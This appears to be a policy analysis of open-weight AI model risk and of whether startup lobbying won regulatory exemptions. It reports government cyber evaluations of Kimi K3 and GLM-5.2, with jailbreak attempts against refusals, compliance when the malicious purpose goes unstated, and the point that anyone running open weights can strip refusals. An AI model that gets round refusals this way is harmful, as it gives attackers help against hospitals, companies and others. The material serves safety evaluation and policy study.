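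A short lag has a less obvious effect on marginal risk, because the effect depends on which models are compared. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. If Moonshot had kept K3 to itself, attackers would have had to wait only a few weeks for something at least as strong, so K3 added very little risk compared with the next open model. But the same reasoning applies to GLM-5.3, because another model would soon have followed it, and to every later release. A regulator who compares each open model only with other open models may never object to any of them, even if together they add a lot of risk. The comparison should also include closed models available at the time, with their safeguards on.

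### What the evaluations found

Governments and laboratories have tested open models more thoroughly since 2025. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For this study, its researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined criminal might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. This is the right way to test an open model because it does not rely on safeguards that users can remove, but the study's weakness is that OpenAI was judging its own product.

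CAISI tested a Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It was then the most capable model from any Chinese developer but still trailed the leading American ones.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, with no help from Z.ai. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each step from triggering a flaw to taking control of the machine. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

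In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI tried public tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals at all on its cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The difference probably comes from how the two groups worded their tasks. CAISI says these results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it can remove the refusals.

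*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 as an online service and four days before its weights were due to be released. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

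The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Nobody was defending the network, so K3 might succeed against a small, badly protected company but probably not against a bank.

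For these tests, the institutes switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which makes sense for measuring ability. But a criminal can't do that. He has to choose between a stronger closed model, where he may be blocked and reported, and a weaker open one, where he won't be. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so some criminals would find the weaker model more useful.

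### Amodei's proposal and the replies to it

In his July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei argued that the government should regulate models by what they can do, whether or not their weights are open. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. The part of his case that concerns misuse runs as follows:

1. The danger comes from models that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.
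2. Open weights may increase that danger, because developers cannot easily guard, monitor or withdraw them.
3. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not help, because attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".
4. Therefore governments should require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and let the results decide.

He would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. His larger worry was that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States and use them for war and repression. To prevent this, he wanted tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation. He noted that a dangerous model trained in secret for an army would never be published.

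Amodei was partly answering NVIDIA's industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open models with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The comparison with open-source software fits cybersecurity better, because a software company can fix a flaw within days.

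Critics replied that the position suits Anthropic's business. The Next Web called it coherent but convenient and said Anthropic had "a direct commercial injury", since the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect companies like his from competition but said this had never been his goal. As with SB 53, mandatory tests would cost Anthropic less than they would cost companies that don't already run them.

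Lambert complains of exaggeration. He cites Anthropic's April warning that the fallout from the spread of Mythos-like abilities "could be severe", and thinks such language led federal officials to see these models as a kind of weapon. The first months after GLM-5.3's release were milder than the warning suggested, though they provide no evidence about biological risks.

The proposal has practical problems too. Amodei didn't define "sufficiently" capable, the threshold that would determine whether a small laboratory has to comply. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work. An American requirement would bind Amazon, Meta and Nvidia but not Moonshot or Z.ai, which made the strongest open models of 2026. He hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would hurt it as well.

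### The argument that safety depends on deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who helped develop the marginal-risk method, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model by itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a charity from a fraudster. Whether the email is harmful depends on who sends it and to whom, so spam filters are a better place to stop it than the model. With Bommasani and the method's other developers, they made a similar point about sexual images. Nobody can recall the image models, but governments can act against the people who distribute versions adapted to depict a particular victim, and social media companies can take the pictures down.

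CAISI's tests give open-source advocates some support. GLM-5.2 refused requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and accepted the same kind of work when the user didn't, though a security team might have made either request. A rule that relied on refusals would stop criminals careless enough to state their purpose, but it would also frustrate legitimate researchers.

But the argument favours open weights less than it might seem to, because a closed developer is part of the deployment. It can see that one account has asked for attacks on forty hospitals, which no single request would reveal, and close the account. Publishing the weights removes that safeguard, so the other safeguards have to do more. Those against email fraud are strong, but there are far fewer against biological weapons, and the model may be one of the few places where anybody could intervene.

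### Should open models skip review before release?

The White House's August 2026 framework left open models out of its voluntary review of advanced models. That fits badly with the purpose of such a review, which can prevent harm from both kinds of model but matters more for open ones because a company can't fix copies people already have. Suppose a company releases a model and a month later someone discovers that it gives real help with a dangerous virus. If the model is closed, the company can block those requests the same day, limiting the public's exposure to a month. If it is open, the exposure lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy.

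People who defend the exclusion reply that open models usually lag behind closed ones. By the time an open model reaches a given level of capability, they say, officials have probably examined a closed model that is equally capable and would learn little from examining another. This is a fair argument against a long review of every open model, but it fails for a model that is unusually strong in one area. It also overlooks that officials may have relied on the closed model's monitoring and filters when they passed it, and the open model won't have these.

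The other defence is about competition, since delay hurts small developers more than large ones and open models keep prices down for everyone who builds on them. But few small developers publish models this strong. Amazon made the best American one, and Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, by CAISI's account. The delay also need not be long. AISI and CAISI produced their preliminary assessment of K3 within a week of its launch, and the framework allows 30 days.

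A narrower rule could largely address both objections. The government would review an open model only if it was clearly more capable in cybersecurity or biology than the open models already available. Amazon's Ergo would probably have been exempt when it came out in December 2026, because its general score was below that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. Kimi K3 would have qualified for review in July. To keep a series of small improvements from escaping review, officials could measure each model against a fixed level of ability and raise that level only when defences had improved.

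No American rule required Moonshot to submit K3 for testing, and the institutes could not have stopped the release whatever they found. They could test it beforehand only because Moonshot had put it online eleven days before the weights were due. Such testing is still useful when the institutes can't block a release, because hospitals, banks and software companies can learn from it what capabilities attackers will soon have.

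## Did the underdog argument win these concessions?

Many exemptions for small firms and open models fit the risks badly, but this does not show that lobbying produced them, because legislators can write poor exemptions on their own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Companies may also ask for a rule that serves the public interest, which would not count as capture under this definition.

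Startups and open-source developers asked for lighter rules, and they often got some. Open-source groups probably won several narrow wording changes. There is much less evidence that the underdog argument led to the larger concessions, such as the veto of SB 1047 or the revenue thresholds in state laws.

### How to infer influence

Nobody can negotiate a law a second time without the lobbyists to see what would change. An outsider can only check whether events look the way they would if the lobbying had worked:

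- *Timing.* The request came before the change.
- *Wording.* The final text matches the request, preferably in a detail that nobody else wanted.
- *Other causes.* No rival explanation accounts for the change equally well.
- *Comparison.* Similar cases in which nobody made the argument turned out differently.

A request that came after a change can't have caused it, but an earlier request proves little, because lobbyists often ask for things a government is already planning. Similar wording in a request and a law is better evidence if lawmakers were unlikely to choose that wording anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that startups' lobbying affected a law, and that effective lobbying would certainly have produced a particular clause. If the clause is an exemption for small firms that legislators would have included nine times out of ten without lobbying, finding it should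 raise the observer's estimate to only about 53%. If legislators would have written the clause only one time in ten without lobbying, finding it should raise the estimate to about 91%.

Those percentages are invented, but the cases do differ in this way. Many legislators would think of sparing small firms without being prompted, but few would think of exempting open-source operating systems from a law on age checks. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), similarly argues that a rule that suits a group's preferences does not by itself establish that the group captured the regulator.

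Comparison is the hardest check to apply, because there are few AI laws and startups complained about most of them.

### The evidence case by case

| Concession | Did the request come first? | Does the text match it? | Are other causes weaker? | What happened in similar cases? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, though Microsoft made the same argument earlier | Partly: lighter duties, but not the absence of rules that Mistral wanted | No: France and Germany wanted their own AI companies | No close comparison | Startups probably helped, mainly as national champions |
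| EU relief for small firms | Not clearly: the 2021 draft already had some | Partly | No: the EU favours small firms generally | Other EU laws gave similar relief | Would probably have happened anyway |
| SB 1047: shutdown and fine-tuning amendments | Yes | Closely | Mostly | No close comparison | Probably won by startups and open-source developers |
| SB 1047: veto | Yes | No: Newsom objected that the bill missed small models | No: large developers and senior Democrats also opposed it | Newsom signed SB 53 although investors still objected | Unproven |
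| State revenue thresholds | Investors complained first, but did not ask for this | Partly: California's stated reason echoes the complaint | No: sponsors already wanted to target the largest developers | New York and Illinois copied California | Indirect influence at most |
| Colorado's replacement law | Yes | Poorly: firms of every size got relief | No: larger businesses objected and xAI sued | No close comparison | Small firms helped the case, but larger ones gained more |
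| Age-attestation exemption | Yes | Closely | Yes, apart from the objection being correct | Colorado wrote a similar exemption | Won by open-source developers, on technical grounds |
| August 2026 federal framework | Yes, by two weeks, but about a different measure | Poorly | No: officials already favoured open models, and Nvidia and Microsoft were lobbying | The September accord made no exception for open models | Unproven |

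The best evidence that open-source developers influenced regulation comes from the age-attestation case, but that case is weak evidence that the underdog argument worked. The developers' objection was technical and did not depend on their size. The same was true of the Open Source Initiative's objection to the EU code of practice.

The two California bills are the nearest thing to a comparison. Many of the same investors opposed both, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, so their opposition alone doesn't explain his decisions. However, SB 53 also had a revenue threshold and didn't require outside audits, which made their complaint weaker the second time. The underdog argument may have helped defeat SB 1047, and legislators may then have written SB 53 to answer it.

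### National champions and rivalry with China

In Europe, the arguments for small AI companies and for national ones are hard to separate because they were about the same companies. Aleph Alpha's founder attended the German cabinet's retreat in August 2023, where he met the whole government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral's chief executive and its adviser Cédric O sat on a French government committee on generative AI, alongside Meta and Google. Few companies as small as Aleph Alpha and Mistral get such invitations. Ministers probably invited them because they wanted a European rival to OpenAI rather than out of sympathy for small firms, since no minister argued for EleutherAI, which was also small.

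Rivalry with other countries can also influence voters. *International Economic Relations and American Support for Antitrust Policy*, a survey experiment on competition law, found that people were especially concerned about disadvantaging American firms against foreign ones. That gives politicians a reason to regulate American developers of every size less strictly. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies regularly told policymakers the United States had to avoid regulation to beat China.

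Rivalry with China explains the Trump administration's support for American open models fairly well. It explains much less well why officials did not ban Chinese open models in July 2026, since a ban would have been more hostile to China. The startups were arguing against the China hawks in that dispute, so it is more plausible that they influenced the outcome. But Nvidia was making much the same request, and the administration was already wary of a clash with Beijing.

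### Money and large allies

Campaign money could have influenced legislators before Leading the Future existed. Only four of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 called donations and gifts an important channel of influence. But one of them pointed to Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". The expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Legislators voting on SB 1047 in 2024 therefore had some reason to think about the firm's money, but most of them voted for the bill.

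In Brussels, large companies had far more access than small ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and Google's chief executive once met three commissioners in a day.

Startups' influence is easiest to separate from that of their larger allies where the two disagreed. Small firms often lost these disputes, as they did over the EU's fixed dates, California's AI labelling rules and Colorado's replacement law.

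Linux developers are the main exception, because they won relief that legislators did not mean to give Apple or Microsoft. The revenue thresholds also favour smaller companies, but legislators and advocates of regulation designed those themselves.

### Legislators' own aims

Some exemptions were in the first drafts, including Scott Wiener's original version of SB 1047 and the European Commission's 2021 proposal. People who write safety laws often want to regulate only the largest developers, because those developers build the most capable models.

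Legislators may also expect complaints from small firms and write an exemption to prevent them. The underdog argument can then affect a law before anyone lobbies for it, and comparing the dates of lobbying and exemptions will miss this. California's stated wish to spare smaller companies could be an example, since it came a year after startups campaigned against SB 1047. It could equally reflect Wiener's own view, which he had held from the start.

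### Objections that were correct

Some requests succeeded because they were justified. SB 1047's shutdown clause, for instance, needed correcting, and a large company could have made the same objection.

Slater thinks lawmakers tend to assume that one company builds a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. He cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as another law that adjusts for this. It mostly exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, and places lighter duties on certain "open-source software stewards", organisations that support such software. He says California's open-source developers got their changes because people with technical and legal expertise took part in the legislative process, and warns that projects without such people may have equally good objections that no legislator hears.

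Sympathy for small groups could still have helped them get heard. The cases can't show whether it did, but experiments give some idea of how strong that sympathy is.

### Does underdog framing persuade people?

People tend to favour underdogs. Undark's *Why We Root for the Underdog* (2016) describes an early study of an imaginary sports series, in which 81% of participants backed the team with the worse record. When the researchers asked them to imagine that this team had won the first three games, half of them switched sides.

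*The Appeal of the Underdog* (Vandello, Goldschmied and Richards, 2007) tested the effect in four studies. Describing a competitor as the underdog increased support for it, both in Olympic matches and in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Participants also believed that underdog teams tried harder, which partly explained why they liked those teams. But in a hypothetical sporting event, they supported the team that was less likely to win unless it had more resources than its opponent.

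That limit matters for Little Tech because a startup with a few months of cash fits the image of a sympathetic underdog, but a startup that has raised $3 billion does not, and neither does an investor with $35 billion in capital. If people judge politics as they judged those matches, critics who ask who pays for the startups' campaigns are challenging the weakest part of the underdog argument.

Companies can also benefit from telling an underdog story. In *The Underdog Effect*, Paharia, Keinan and colleagues (2009) gave 181 Americans one of two descriptions of an invented company. In one, the founders had started in a garage with few resources and struggled to succeed. In the other, they came from the industry and had plenty of money. In both, the company had less than $1 million in yearly sales. Participants identified more with the garage company (5.1 out of 7, against 4.1) and were more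 willing to buy from it.

A second experiment, with 222 people, tested disadvantage and determination separately. The company with both scored 4.39 out of 7 for purchase interest, while companies with only one or neither scored between 3.73 and 3.81. In a third experiment, American students were more interested in the underdog company than students in Singapore were, at 4.52 against 3.91, though both groups preferred it to the well-funded one. This difference may be one reason the argument about founders in a garage is more common in Washington than in Brussels, where startups talked more about European sovereignty.

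Large companies can also benefit from having started small. Paharia and colleagues note that these companies use underdog stories too, and that Google and Apple include the garages where they began in their official histories.

Naming a large opponent also helps. *The Upside to Large Competitors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises six laboratory and field studies by some of the same researchers. In one, shoppers at a store received a $5 coupon and read an advertisement that mentioned large competitors, small competitors or none. Those who read about large competitors were significantly more likely to buy something, and they bought more items and spent more. Underdog framing in AI policy similarly names OpenAI or Google as well as the startups.

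Small firms start with a lot of goodwill. In Trend Magazine's *Nobody Roots for Goliath* (2024), the political scientist Cindy Kam reports that 86% of Americans think small businesses have a positive effect on the country, compared with 29% for large corporations. When she asked a thousand Americans what small business brought to mind, common answers were "mom and pop", "family-owned" and "local". A venture-backed software company is none of these, so it may get less of that goodwill.

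### The closest test of the argument

All these experiments concerned sports, countries or shopping. The closest test of underdog framing in a dispute over regulation comes from climate policy. Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025), in *Climate regulation’s effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and divided them at random into three groups:

- 800 read that new climate rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, that some small businesses might shut down, and that large companies would suffer less.
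- 800 read the same about companies that emit a lot of greenhouse gas, compared with those that do not.
- 400 read nothing about the effects.

The people who read about small companies supported regulation significantly less than either of the other groups. The effect was greater among people who disliked big corporations, so the framing led people hostile to large companies to oppose a rule that would regulate them. Andreessen Horowitz uses a very similar framing when it tells legislators that a safety bill will help big technology companies.

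Some people believed the claim without having read it. In a separate survey of 2,000 adults, 21% thought small and medium-sized companies would find climate rules hardest to follow, while 35% named heavy emitters. Those who named the smaller companies supported regulation less, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology.

The experiment still differs from a real debate. Participants read the claim stated as fact, heard no reply and gave their opinions immediately. In AI policy, supporters of a bill can answer that it exempts small firms. Menon and colleagues similarly advise politicians working on climate policy to protect small businesses in the rules and to make sure the public knows. A legislator who followed that advice on AI would add a size threshold even if no startup had asked for one.

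*Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* showed people in seven countries descriptions of possible AI rules with varying features to find out which features they preferred. On average, respondents favoured safety over innovation, government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones. Support for regulation did not depend on political ideology or trust in technology firms. A legislator who weakened a safety rule to help innovation would therefore go against what most of these respondents wanted. The results do not show whether respondents would change their minds after hearing that the rule hurt startups most.

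### Studies of industry influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, to ask which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how companies were trying to bring them about. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through academic research came up in ten.

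Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. This is nearly the opposite of the underdog argument, in which incumbents want strict rules to keep rivals out. Only three interviews covered using regulation against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies had not yet sold enough to have a market worth protecting. The other said barriers to entry hardly mattered for "billion-dollar training runs". Both answers date from early 2024, and the first applies much less to companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

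The experts mentioned methods that small firms had used. One cited attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its compute threshold, and two independently mentioned Cédric O's move from government to Mistral. But most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, including Andreessen Horowitz. They warn that making such accusations too early can do harm, and cite a 2021 study by Adler on taxis and ride-hailing in Boston. According to the study's title, "a regulatory capture frame legitimized the deregulation" of the industry. The newcomers included Uber, already a very large company, so the case is a precedent for an underdog argument that did not depend on being small.

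Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), a group led from Trinity College Dublin, counted examples in the news instead. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they listed 27 mechanisms that companies and governments use and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Members of the group had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final AI Act talks. The list includes "playing victim", which means complaining publicly of unfair rules, and using small and medium-sized firms to oppose a policy.

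The study also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15 articles). The claim that rules protect large firms from small ones was not among the 11 recurring arguments. This suggests the claim was not a leading theme in this coverage, though the study concentrated on the largest companies, which have little reason to make it.

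The count depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussion they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and none in common for 35. The categories also assume part of the conclusion, because a company that complains of an unfair rule may be right. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture had occurred or what caused it.

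Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

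These results count against one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They are less informative about startups, because the researchers put businesses of all sizes in one category. The researchers also left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so they could easily have excluded short objections from volunteer developers.

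Citations in a comment do not show whether the regulator acted on it. Tran and colleagues could not compare the comments with outcomes because many of the proposals they studied had not yet led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments they reject, especially those from well-funded groups, to protect a rule from legal challenge. An agency may therefore quote a startup's letter in an official document without having changed the rule in response.

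None of these studies compares a rule with what lawmakers would have written without the lobbying. None separates the influence of startups from that of large companies, or tests whether underdog framing persuades legislators more than other arguments do. Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving legislative staff the same objection to a bill, attributed at random to a startup, a large company or nobody, and asking which changes they would recommend.
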